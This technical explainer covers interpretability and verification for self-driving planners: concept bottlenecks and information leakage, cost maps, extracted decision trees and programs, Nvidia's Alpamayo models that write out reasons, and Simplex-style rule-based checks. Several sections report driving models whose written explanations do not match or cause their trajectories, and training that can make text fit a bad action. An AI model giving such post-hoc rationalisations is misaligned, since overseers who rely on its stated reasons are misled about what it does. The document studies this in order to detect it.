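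CW-Net starts from a finished planner. A scene encoder condenses the sensor data, and the planner generates a set of candidate trajectories and computes an embedding z for each one. This embedding is a list of numbers that no person can interpret. A final reward layer, R, turns z into a score, and the car takes the highest-scoring candidate.

Kenny and colleagues freeze everything up to z and replace R with a concept classifier C, which turns z into a short list of values for named concepts, and a new reward layer R′, which takes only that list as input. The car now chooses the candidate with the highest R′(C(z)).

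Only the two new parts, C and R′, need training. C learns to match the concept labels attached to a set of scenes. The MIT News article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports 130 million labelled examples. R′ has to turn the concept values into good choices, and the researchers designed the wrapper to mimic the decisions of the planner it is built into.

This design makes it much easier to test whether a concept affected a decision. For "close to cyclist", an engineer can set that value to zero for every candidate and recompute the ranking, rather than erase a cyclist from a photograph and risk changing something else. The recomputation is still necessary because, although the bottleneck guarantees that the decision depended only on the concept values, R′ may have given almost no weight to a concept highlighted on the display.

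The explanation is also faithful only to the wrapped planner. Kenny and colleagues report driving performance within 1% of the original's, which is a good result for a planner that has to base its decisions on a short list of concepts. But two planners with nearly equal average scores can choose differently in rare scenes, or choose the same trajectory for different reasons, so an engineer who wants to know why the original planner braked has only an explanation of a surrogate.

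### What the road tests found

The concept classifier was much less accurate than the driving. In the preprint, its precision was 23%, so fewer than one in four of the concepts it reported matched the labels. Its recall was 77%, so it detected about three quarters of the concepts that were present. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.31.

Kenny and colleagues ran three tests with a safety driver, on a closed course or private lot. Tomov also mentions data from public roads around Las Vegas. The planner was an earlier experimental version with known gaps, which suited tests of whether explanations would help a driver understand surprising behaviour.

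In one test, which involved a parked vehicle, the concept classifier ran in parallel with the original planner and did not affect its decision, so the classifier's output was a post-hoc explanation. Even if the driver learned something from that explanation, the test is not evidence for explanations that are faithful by construction.

In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle, though none was there. The explanation faithfully reported a false perception. Tomov attributes the error to the planner's past training data. The concept classifier could also be the cause, since it has a precision of 23% and a false "approaching stopped vehicle" output would make the wrapped car brake too. Running the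 original reward layer in the same spot would help to distinguish between these two causes.

The cyclist test matters most for safety. The car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the driver concluded that the planner had detected the cyclist. The explanations indicated that it had not, and the driver became more careful. Follow-up analysis confirmed that the planner had not based its decisions on the cyclist. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision. A separate, rule-based emergency braking system stopped the car when it got too close.

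The explanation revealed a serious fault that was not visible in the car's behaviour, and collision counts would have missed it because there were no collisions. But the explanation did not stop the car, and in a robotaxi without a safety driver nobody would have been reading it. The evidence was also the absence of a concept, which is harder to interpret than its presence. At 77% recall, the classifier misses nearly a quarter of the concepts present, so a single approach to a cyclist with no cyclist in the explanation would have been weak evidence of a fault. Repeated approaches were stronger evidence, although a classifier that misses a cyclist once will often miss the same cyclist again.

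An online study tested whether explanations correct such beliefs in people who are not professional drivers. Its 120 participants saw real driving situations from Las Vegas. Mean agreement with the mistaken belief about the car was 3.37 among those who received CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 among those who did not. The difference is large, but it concerns beliefs about selected situations and doesn't show how people would cope with the many false alarms that a precision of 23% implies.

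Kenny told MIT News that causal faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations", but a guarantee about the driving requires more. Because R′ takes only a short list of numbers, a verifier could plausibly prove a rule about it, for instance that if two candidates are otherwise equal, R′ always ranks the one that is not close to a cyclist higher. The proof would assume that C reports cyclists correctly. That assumption failed in the cyclist test, so R′ could have satisfied the rule even though the planner chose the collision.

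### Concepts that carry hidden information

Kenny and colleagues also report an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.95 for the part of CW-Net that ranks trajectories, which is odd because the concepts it uses are wrong so often. A concept value may be a poor yes-or-no answer but still be useful as a matter of degree, which would be harmless. The other possible explanation is information leakage, in which the concept values carry information that their names do not cover.

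Suppose C outputs 0.31 for "close to cyclist" on a wet road and 0.34 on a dry one, with no cyclist in either scene. A person reads both values as "probably no cyclist". R′ can learn to use the difference to distinguish wet roads from dry ones and choose a lower speed on the wet road. The decision still passes through the concept layer, but the displayed concepts don't show that the wet road caused it.

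*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells one about B. Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the network's value for it, and Y the decision. Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), meaning that the network's value predicts the decision better than the true value does. The network's value can also leak information about other concepts. Leakage can occur even when the network classifies every concept correctly, because a value can be on the correct side of 0.5 in every scene and still encode the weather in its second decimal place.

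The risk depends on how engineers train the two parts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) distinguishes three methods. In independent training, the decision layer learns from the true concept labels rather than the classifier's outputs. In sequential training, engineers train the classifier first and then fit the decision layer to its outputs. In joint training, both parts learn together to minimise a weighted sum of concept and decision errors, which rewards the classifier for encoding useful extra information in its concept values. The paper also describes a demonstration in which the task is to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, with only two concepts active. The classifier's probabilities preserve some of the image's structure, which the decision layer can use.

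Leakage does not make the system perform worse, so ordinary testing won't reveal it, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. Its example is a model that recognises men in photographs by hiding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Researchers have devised several direct tests:

- *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains the model with the concept labels shuffled among the images, so that they carry no information about the picture. A model that decides by the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on a task with ten classes.
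- The same paper replaces the network's concept values with the true ones. If accuracy drops, the decision layer was using something other than the concepts.
- *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* takes the concepts that are least related to the task and trains two simple classifiers on them, one with the true labels and one with the network's values. A large advantage for the second indicates leakage.

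In the shuffling test, one established type of concept model leaked strongly because its decision layer used class information carried in the continuous concept values. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage. The tests used image classification tasks, but engineers could run the second one on a planner like CW-Net without retraining it, by giving R′ the true concept labels and checking whether the driving gets worse. Worse driving would mean that the display leaves out information the planner uses.

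Rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 before the decision reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that binary concepts still leak, though less. This is presumably because a network can put information into its mistakes, for example by reporting a cyclist whenever the road is wet. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which describes such "hard" models, explains that leakage undermines interventions as well as the display. An engineer who sets "close to cyclist" to zero by hand also erases any other information in that number, so the recomputed ranking no longer shows the effect of the cyclist alone.

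### Situations outside the concept list

Somebody has to write the list of concepts, and any list will omit some things that occur on open roads. For example, a planner with no concept for debris may encounter a mattress. If the concept layer is a true bottleneck, R′ can react to the mattress only if it triggers another concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". If the car does avoid the mattress smoothly, information about it probably leaked through the concept layer. An incomplete list therefore reduces either driving ability or faithfulness. MIT News mentions adding concepts as a direction for future work, but a longer list needs more labels, and C already has trouble with the present one.

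Some researchers derive the concepts from the planner's own network. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the planner's internal activations as a combination of a few active units from a large set. People then name each unit by looking at the scenes that activate it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* applied this to a simple planner with a single camera. Without any labels, clusters of these units recovered the intended route with 98.3% accuracy, and others matched speed and braking. Turning a single unit up or down shifted the planned path sideways, bent it or made the car brake, and the effect grew steadily with the size of the change, which is good evidence that those units influence the plan. *Driving the Wrong Way* uses discovered concepts to explain why a planner scored one candidate trajectory above another.

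This approach can find concepts that nobody had thought of, such as a cue the planner should not be using, and it does not reduce the planner's capacity. But it has no bottleneck, so the planner decides as it did before rather than through the named concepts. People name the concepts by looking at examples, and whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct has no name.

### Cost maps

A planner without named concepts can still be readable if it maps how desirable each position is. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) trains a network that takes ten lidar sweeps and a detailed street map and computes a cost for every position around the car, at each of several moments over the next three seconds. Better positions have lower costs. If sᵗ is the car's position at moment t and cᵗ is the cost map for that moment, the best trajectory minimises Σₜ cᵗ(sᵗ).

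Finding the exact lowest-cost path among all those a car can physically follow is computationally intractable. The planner therefore samples many drivable paths (straight lines, circular arcs and curves in which the steering angle changes steadily) and combines them with different accelerations. It then adds up the costs along each resulting trajectory and chooses the one with the lowest total.

Nobody can label the correct cost of a patch of road, so Zeng and colleagues trained the cost map by comparing paths. For each recorded drive, they generated random alternatives to the human's path. The human's path must have a lower cost than each alternative by a margin, which grows with the distance between the two paths and increases further if the alternative breaks a traffic rule or hits something. Each training step corrects the largest shortfall from these margins. The same network also learns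 to detect vehicles and forecast their movements.

They tested the planner on 1,000 recorded scenarios from North American cities:

| Planner | Distance from human path after 3 s | Collisions within 3 s | Crossed a solid yellow line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 1.92 m | 1.72% | 5.38% |
| Following the lane and the car ahead | 2.80 m | 2.39% | 0.64% |
| Hand-written costs | 2.99 m | 2.21% | 5.02% |
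| Learned cost map | 2.35 m | 0.78% | 2.99% |

The imitation learner stayed closest to the human's path but collided more than twice as often as the cost-map planner. A "collision" here means that the planned path overlapped another vehicle's recorded path. Overlaps with pedestrians and cyclists were not counted, and the other vehicles could not react.

Zeng and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method missing. Without the extra margin for broken rules, the collision rate rose from 0.78% to 1.40%. Removing the detection training too left it almost unchanged, at 1.42%. The readable detections helped people understand the planner, but the knowledge of traffic rules seems to have produced most of the safety gain.

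A cost map faithfully shows the basis for the planner's choice, because the planner compares candidates only by those costs. An engineer can see at a glance that the planner treats the next lane as free, but the map doesn't show why a place has a high cost. The costs and the detections also come from separate branches of the network, so the display can show a car where the cost map indicates empty road. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) addressed this mismatch by computing the cost from the network's estimate of where other road users will be. The costs then match the network's perception, even when that perception is wrong. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) applied learned cost maps to cars with only cameras, using a planner that scores about a thousand template trajectories.

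### Decision trees

Planners with cost maps or concept layers still have a large network before the readable part. A decision tree can instead make the whole decision, by applying a series of simple tests (is the gap below 20 metres? is the closing speed above 5 metres per second?) that end in an action. Trees are hard to train directly by reinforcement learning, so VIPER, the method Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) present in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trains a network first and then copies it into a tree.

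VIPER runs the system with the current tree, records the situations that arise, labels each with the action the network would have taken, and trains a new tree on all the labelled situations so far. Using the tree's own runs counters the drift that weakens behaviour cloning. VIPER also weights each situation by how bad the worst available action would be there. A small steering difference hardly matters on an empty straight road, but the wrong choice at a crossing can be fatal, so the tree uses its limited number of tests on crossings. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, while the same procedure without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes.

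A decision tree divides all possible situations into regions with flat boundaries and applies one action in each. If the physics is equally simple, a standard logic solver can check every situation at once. Bastani and colleagues did this for a toy version of Pong, in which the player must keep a ball bouncing around a box from getting past the paddle. Their 31-node tree had played 50 test games perfectly. To prove that it never loses, they only needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the box always returns there within 40 steps.

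The solver found that the paddle can oscillate and miss the ball when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. Fifty games without a loss show only, with 95% confidence, that the tree loses fewer than about 6% of games. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one question at the top, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the fault. The original network did not have this fault, but nobody could tell whether it had others.

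### Short programs

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, extracted programs instead of trees and tested them in the racing simulator TORCS. A person first writes a sketch that fixes the general form of the program. Here, the sketch let the program switch between several PID controllers, standard formulas that correct an error according to its present size, its recent total and its rate of change. A search then fills in the conditions and the numbers so that the program imitates a trained network.

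The resulting program for the accelerator fits in three lines and uses two of the 29 available sensors. It sets the target engine speed to 0.44 on the simulator's scale if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and to 0.40 otherwise.

The program was slower than the network but much more robust. It took 61.6 seconds per lap on the easier track, against the network's 54.3, and 2:39 on the harder one, against 1:50. Verma and colleagues then tested both on four tracks not used to train either. The program finished all four, and the network crashed on every one. When the two sensors that the program relies on failed half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres. A plausible reason for the difference is that a short program has little capacity to memorise the peculiarities of one track.

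Verma and colleagues proved a more modest result. If the engine speed has barely changed over the last six readings, the accelerator command changes by no more than 0.49 from one step to the next. They also proved limits on the size of the commands, but the simulator already cuts commands off at much narrower limits. They did not prove that the car stays on the track, which would require a model of the car and the track as well as the program.

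Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) include such a model in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. They extracted the program "apply −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity" for a motor that has to keep a pendulum upright. As in the proof for the emergency brake, the pendulum stays up if there is a set of safe states that includes every starting state and that the pendulum can never leave under the program. Here a solver, rather than a designer, finds that set.

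| Task | Controller | Proven property | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong (Bastani and colleagues) | repaired 31-node tree | never misses the ball | exact physics, minimum vertical speed |
| Atari Pong (Bastani and colleagues) | 769-node tree | same move after small changes to the inputs | only around five sampled states |
| Moving cart with a pole (Bastani and colleagues) | 3-node tree | pole stays up for ten time steps | linear approximation of the physics |
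| Racing in TORCS (Verma and colleagues) | short program | no sudden change of acceleration | nearly steady engine speed |
| Pendulum (Zhu and colleagues) | one-line formula | never tips past 90° | starts within 20°, approximated physics |

As with any surrogate, these proofs do not apply to the network that the tree or program imitates. Zhu and colleagues therefore leave the network in control and keep the verified program on standby as a safety shield. This use falls under rule-based checks.

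### How far the proofs have scaled

All the controllers in the table receive exact quantities such as the position of a ball. A car would have to obtain them from a perception network, and the proof would hold only if that network were right. The trees can also become very large. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to come close to the neural controller's performance, and they report no safety proof for it. A tree of that size isn't readable either. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that one can always compute which rules led to an action in a VIPER tree, but that people cannot follow a deep one. Research on extracted programs has also been limited to small tasks. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) still uses TORCS, along with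 a parking task and a simple grid world.

Recent work has made more progress by shrinking the network and verifying it directly on camera images. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained a large steering network in the driving simulator CARLA and copied it into smaller ones with between 5,152 and 101,888 units. The networks only steer, while the car drives at a constant 20 miles per hour and may stray up to 0.67 metres from the middle of its lane.

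Ghalan and colleagues modelled fog by rendering the same view twice, once clear and once foggy, and blending the two as x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1. The verifier therefore handles one unknown number instead of thousands of pixels. It bounds how far the steering can deviate from its clear-weather value for every s at once, at 133 points along one of the two test roads. If the average deviation over the lap stays below a limit, the network receives a certificate. The researchers did the same for night and low sun.

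The certificates agreed with test drives in all six cases on a highway and in four of six on a road with tighter corners. In the other two cases, the networks drove well but were not certified. Withholding the certificates was legitimate, because the verifier had found patterns of fog or darkness, varying from place to place, that pushed the average over the limit.

A network trained only in clear weather left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. Yet at the strengths used in those drives, its average steering deviation was only 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues point to intermediate strengths, where the deviation reached 1.01 and 1.87 times the limit, and conclude that the verifier had found a failure between the test cases. But the car failed at full strength, where the criterion was satisfied. This is probably because the criterion averages over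 the whole lap, so errors to the left and right can cancel, while a real car leaves its lane at a single bad corner. The bound on the steering is mathematically sound, but concluding from it that the car stays in its lane relies on a simplified model of the car and a reaction time of 1.85 seconds, which the researchers fitted to earlier failures.

Language models offer a different way to get readable controllers for harder traffic. In *ADRD* (2025), a language model writes driving tactics in plain English and then turns them into a decision tree in Python code. In one high-speed scenario, a network trained by reinforcement learning moved into a more dangerous lane, while the generated tactic followed traffic in a safer one. Experts can read and edit both the tactic and the code. Only the code drives the car, so any proof has to be about the code. An engineer who reads only the English has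 to trust that the language model translated it correctly.

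## Driving models that write out their reasons

A vision-language-action model like Nvidia's Alpamayo can write a sentence such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" before it outputs each trajectory. People can understand that sentence without learning to read a cost map or a decision tree, but whether it explains the trajectory depends on how the model produces them both.

Researchers first collected explanations written by people, as in BDD-X (2018), a small dataset describing what drivers did and why. DriveGPT4 and LingoQA, both from 2024, used partly automated labelling to get richer text. The British company Wayve built LINGO-1 (2023), which commented on drives, and LINGO-2 (2024), which also controlled the car. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia criticises much of the existing data. Some of the text names no action ("should be cautious"), and some gives reasons that explain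 nothing, such as sunny weather. Some refers to events that happened after the decision, because the labeller had seen the whole clip.

Nvidia built its own dataset and model to avoid these faults. It has since renamed the model Alpamayo 1. Panda and colleagues ran their object-removal tests on this version.

### From camera images to a trajectory

Alpamayo-R1 consists of two networks. The first is a language model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion as tokens, the units it processes. It then writes the reason for a driving decision, one token at a time. Nvidia calls this text a chain of causation because it has to link the decision to the things in the scene that led to it.

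Each layer of the language model stores a key vector and a value vector for every token in a key-value cache, which later steps can look up. The second network, the action expert, reads this cache to produce the trajectory. As Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, each layer of the action expert attends to the full cache of the matching language-model layer. That cache covers the images and the motion history as well as the written text.

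The action expert starts from random noise and turns it into a plan. A plan, a, is a list of 64 pairs of numbers, giving an acceleration and a curvature for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. In training, engineers blend a recorded plan with noise ε, as aₜ = ta + (1 − t)ε with t between 0 and 1. They train the network to output a − ε, the direction from the noise to the plan. On the road, the action expert begins with pure noise and repeats a small step, usually ten times:

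aₜ₊₀.₁ = aₜ + 0.1 · v(aₜ, images, motion, text)

Here v is the network's output. A simple formula for vehicle motion then converts accelerations and curvatures into positions.

Most of Alpamayo-R1's computing time goes to writing text. On a high-end graphics card, each plan takes 99 milliseconds. Writing about 40 tokens of text takes 70 milliseconds of that, and producing the trajectory takes less than 9.

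### How Nvidia labelled the reasons

The dataset contains 700,000 video segments, each built around a moment of decision, typically half a second before the car's behaviour changed. Annotators first saw only the two seconds before that moment and marked whatever might matter, such as a stopped car or a yellow light. They then saw the next six seconds and chose the driver's first decision from a fixed list of seven speed decisions (such as "yield") and eight position decisions (such as "lane change"). Finally, they wrote a reason using only things they had marked in the first step, along with the route or traffic rules where these applied, so later events stayed out of the explanation.

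People checked roughly a tenth of the labels. Large models such as GPT-5 generated the rest by similar steps. GPT-5 also graded a sample of 2,000, which may have included some labels it had generated. However, its grades matched those of human graders 92% of the time.

Even a perfect label records only why an observer thinks a human driver slowed down. Training on such labels teaches the language model to write what the observer would write, but the labels contain no information about what influences the action expert.

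### Rewarding agreement between text and action

After this imitation stage, Nvidia applied reinforcement learning. The model produces several pairs of text and trajectory for the same scene, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The score has three parts:

- A large reasoning model grades the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference label.
- A rule-based program converts the trajectory into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended manoeuvre from the text, and awards 1 if they match in both speed and direction. Otherwise, or if it cannot interpret the text, it awards 0.
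- A trajectory score penalises distance from the human's path, collisions and jerky motion.

Nvidia tested different combinations on a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Distance from human trajectory | Grade for the text | Agreement of text and action | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reward for the text | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
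| + reward for agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reward for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row shows that rewarding good text alone made the text much better but less reliable as a guide to what the car would do, so judging these models by their explanations can be misleading. Adding the agreement reward reversed that decline and improved the trajectories too. Some of the rise in agreement is unsurprising, since the training rewarded the property the test measured.

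In a separate comparison, Nvidia trained one model with written reasons and another with trajectories only. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six trajectories was on average 0.868 metres from the human driver's for the model trained with reasons and 0.994 metres for the other. The car left the road in 11% of 75 simulated scenarios with reasons and 17% without them, a reduction of 35%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scenario and well within the margin of error. Nvidia's later fact sheet, *LLM Info* (2026), instead gives 35% as the reduction in close encounters. These results show that training with reasons can help, but the training may have improved the shared network without the text affecting how the car drives.

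### Agreement is weaker than faithfulness

In Alpamayo, the trajectory is a function g(images, motion, text), so the action expert can react to a pedestrian the text omits, or fail to react to one it mentions. The language model processes the images before it writes anything, so the image part of the cache doesn't depend on the text. If the action expert received only the text, the trajectory would be g(text), and nothing missing from the text could affect it. The concept layer in CW-Net is a bottleneck of this kind.

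At the crossing with a red light, a slowing van and a pedestrian, the text might give the pedestrian as the reason for stopping when the action expert was reacting to the van. If the trajectory stops, the agreement reward is still 1, because the program compares only the manoeuvres. The text also gets full marks if the annotator named the pedestrian. Neither reward detects that the explanation gives the wrong cause. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, calls this risk post-hoc rationalization.

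### Experiments that change the text

Researchers can test for this problem by replacing the text and checking whether the trajectory changes. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) did so in *More Than Meets the Eye?* with models they trained on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives. One version wrote reasons before its trajectory, a second did not, and a third neither wrote reasons nor received images. All three received the car's speed, past positions and route as text. Their simulated driving scores were nearly identical, at 92.4, 92.6 and 92.5. Without the speed, positions and route, the version that wrote reasons scored only 79.2.

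Song and colleagues then replaced the decision in the written reason with an incompatible one from another scene. The score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. But replacing the images with a contradictory scene made even less difference (92.27), so the benchmark may explain this result as much as the text does. A car that continues its present motion seems to do well in most of these scenarios. They got stronger evidence by mirroring the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the text still justified the correct manoeuvre, but the trajectory went the other way.

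*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026) measures how far the trajectories of four released models move, which is more sensitive than a driving score. The researchers kept the images fixed, edited each model's own text and let the model compute a new trajectory. Because a network may react to any new wording, they subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase. The table gives the remaining shifts in metres, averaged over the trajectory, with the full effect of blanking the cameras for comparison. AutoVLA and ORION are driving models from other developers.

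| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |
| Text replaced by dots | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Decision rewritten by a language model | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decision negated | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.37 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

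For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its content. Alpamayo 1.5 gave the most favourable result, as all three changes of content moved its trajectory, and rewriting the decision moved the end point by 2.1 metres. The text therefore affects what this model does, although the largest effect was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

But deleting the text changed Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory hardly more than paraphrasing it did. This may be because the action expert can usually produce the same plan from the images and motion, so a correct reason adds little while a false one can make the plan worse. The researchers attribute the difference between the two Alpamayo versions to reinforcement learning, which they say only the later version received. But Nvidia's model card, *Alpamayo-R1.5*, also lists a newer language model, so the comparison does not isolate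 the effect of the training method.

The same study compared unedited text with the trajectory that accompanied it. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5 this happened in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. That figure may understate how often Alpamayo's text and trajectory agree, because many of its sideways moves are brief nudges around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left and returns to its lane on a bend can end up on the right.

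AutoVLA's text and trajectory matched in 93% of these scenes, but the trajectory barely depended on the text. Inserting another scene's decision moved the trajectory by only a centimetre. Both may follow the driving instruction in the model's input, such as "turn left". An agreement test cannot distinguish this case from one in which the trajectory follows the text.

The researchers also erased the object that the models had cited as a reason, then had them write new text. They never cited the missing object again, which is good evidence that the written reasons respond to the images. However, the trajectory did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while the trajectory stayed roughly the same.

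In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 reasons that prescribed incompatible behaviours, and the trajectory did not change. They tried this on only one scene, so it doesn't contradict the average shifts in the table. Their main test has 7,285 questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37% correctly, compared with 71% for the language model it is built on and 46% for random guessing. Answers that the grading program could not interpret counted as wrong, which may explain part of the gap. Across 13 models, accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with trajectory error (r = −0.1). This correlation is between models, so it does not show how much any one model relies on its written reasons.

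Written reasons look more useful in roadworks, where cones and barriers override the usual lane markings. In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on reasons about such scenes, and its trajectory error fell by 9.0% compared with training on trajectories alone. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only agreement between the stated steering action and the trajectory cut the error by a further 3.0%. The reward did not measure the trajectory's accuracy directly, so the stated actions probably contained useful information that the trajectories did not yet reflect. Song and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasons made no difference. The findings may differ because continuing the present motion works poorly in a work zone.

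### Which parts serve the text and which serve the trajectory

Kim and colleagues wanted to make Alpamayo 1.5 smaller by pruning it, so they estimated how much removing each internal unit would change the error in the model's written text and the error in its trajectory. They used gradients to make this estimate and averaged over 100 clips.

The two rankings of units largely agreed up to layer 21 of the language model, whose layers run from 0 to 35, and diverged after that. In the late layers, the units that mattered for the text mainly processed text tokens, while those that mattered for the trajectory also processed images and recent motion. When the researchers kept only the units important for the text, the text stayed intact but the trajectory got worse, and the text broke down when they kept only those important for the trajectory.

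A model damaged by compression can keep writing sensible reasons while it drives worse, so an engineer who checks it by reading its text could miss the damage.

Kim and colleagues propose a method that keeps any unit important for either the text or the driving. With 30% of the parameters removed, it was the only method that kept the text from collapsing, and the resulting model also drove best. In the other models, the broken text may have made the action expert drive worse, or the same cuts may have harmed the text and the driving separately. The study therefore does not show that the text is irrelevant to driving.

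### Written reasons as safety evidence

Nvidia's model card *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes a larger model, released in August 2026, that joins a 32-billion-parameter language model to a 2.3-billion-parameter action expert. Its training data include about 115,000 hours of video and 3.7 million written reasons. Its input covers all sides of the car, and it can name its manoeuvre separately and draw boxes around the objects its answers mention. Nvidia reports a simulated driving score of 1.50 ± 0.13, against 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5, so the improvement is within the margins of error.

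Nvidia says in its announcement that the reasons integrate with the validation workflows of Halos, its safety programme, and support safety work in line with ISO/PAS 8800. In its fact sheet, it describes the decisions as "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". How far these claims hold depends on what the written reasons are required to prove.

Nvidia suggests using the written reasons to find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. Suppose the car fails to slow for a pedestrian. An engineer would look first at perception if the text reads "the path ahead is clear", and at the action expert if it reads "yield to the pedestrian". Sorting thousands of failures this way could save a lot of work, but each label is only a hypothesis. The text may have left out a pedestrian whom the cache did represent, so the engineer still has to rerun the scene with different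 text or an altered image.

Contradictions between the text and the trajectory are firmer evidence because they require no assumption about causes. If the text describes a stop and the trajectory accelerates, at least one of them is wrong, and a program can search millions of recordings for such cases. At the agreement score of 0.83 in Nvidia's test, its program would flag about one scene in six, including those where it could not interpret the text. Training the model on the same rule makes the check less informative, because reinforcement learning can remove a contradiction either by correcting the trajectory or by changing the text to fit a bad one.

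The search also misses errors that the text and trajectory share. Both depend on the language model's processing of the images. If that processing misses a pedestrian, the text may describe a clear road while the trajectory continues ahead, so the two agree even though the car could hit the pedestrian. A large archive of reasons consistent with their trajectories therefore cannot establish a low collision rate.

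The text may also come from a different network than the one that drives the car. Nvidia presents the Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres, while smaller networks trained to imitate them run in vehicles. A teacher's reason for slowing down doesn't explain the student's decision, even if both brake at the same moment. If the student writes its own reasons, engineers have to repeat the deletion and replacement tests on it, since even the two Alpamayo versions responded very differently.

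## Rule-based checks on a learned planner

A checker tests only where a proposed trajectory would take the car, so it can reject a dangerous one even if the planner's explanation is missing or unfaithful.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call the combination of planner, checker and fallback the Simplex architecture, which is older than learned driving. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, developed it so that companies could upgrade control software without endangering the plant that the software runs. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

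Sha explains the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The company runs the fast program, prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items, and checks that the output is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combined system always sorts correctly, however faulty the fast program is.

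A trajectory has no such test of correctness, but the checker can test whether it would leave the car in a situation that the fallback can still handle. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the complex main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that a second controller can manage. The second controller uses the older Boeing 747's control laws, which engineers had understood for decades.

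For a car, let R be a set of situations from which the fallback can keep the car safe indefinitely. Engineers have to prove that the fallback never takes the car out of R, which is the same property as EB(S) ⊆ S for the emergency brake. They also have to prove that the checker accepts a trajectory only if following it until the next check causes no collision and leaves the car in R. If both hold, a car that starts in R stays there, because at every step it either follows an accepted trajectory or uses the fallback.

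The main attraction of this design is that the proof does not depend on the planner. The car would still be safe if the planner had billions of parameters or output random numbers, although it might not reach its destination.

The proof requires that the checker and fallback keep working when the planner's software fails. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran a neural controller and its safety functions on the same chip but isolated them so that a cyberattack or a late output on the neural side would not disable the fallback. They tested the design on a pendulum and on a small rover with a camera and lidar. They could calculate a region from which the fallback recovers for the pendulum. For the rover, they instead set limits on speed and distance from obstacles, which are sensible but do not prove that the fallback will always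 succeed.

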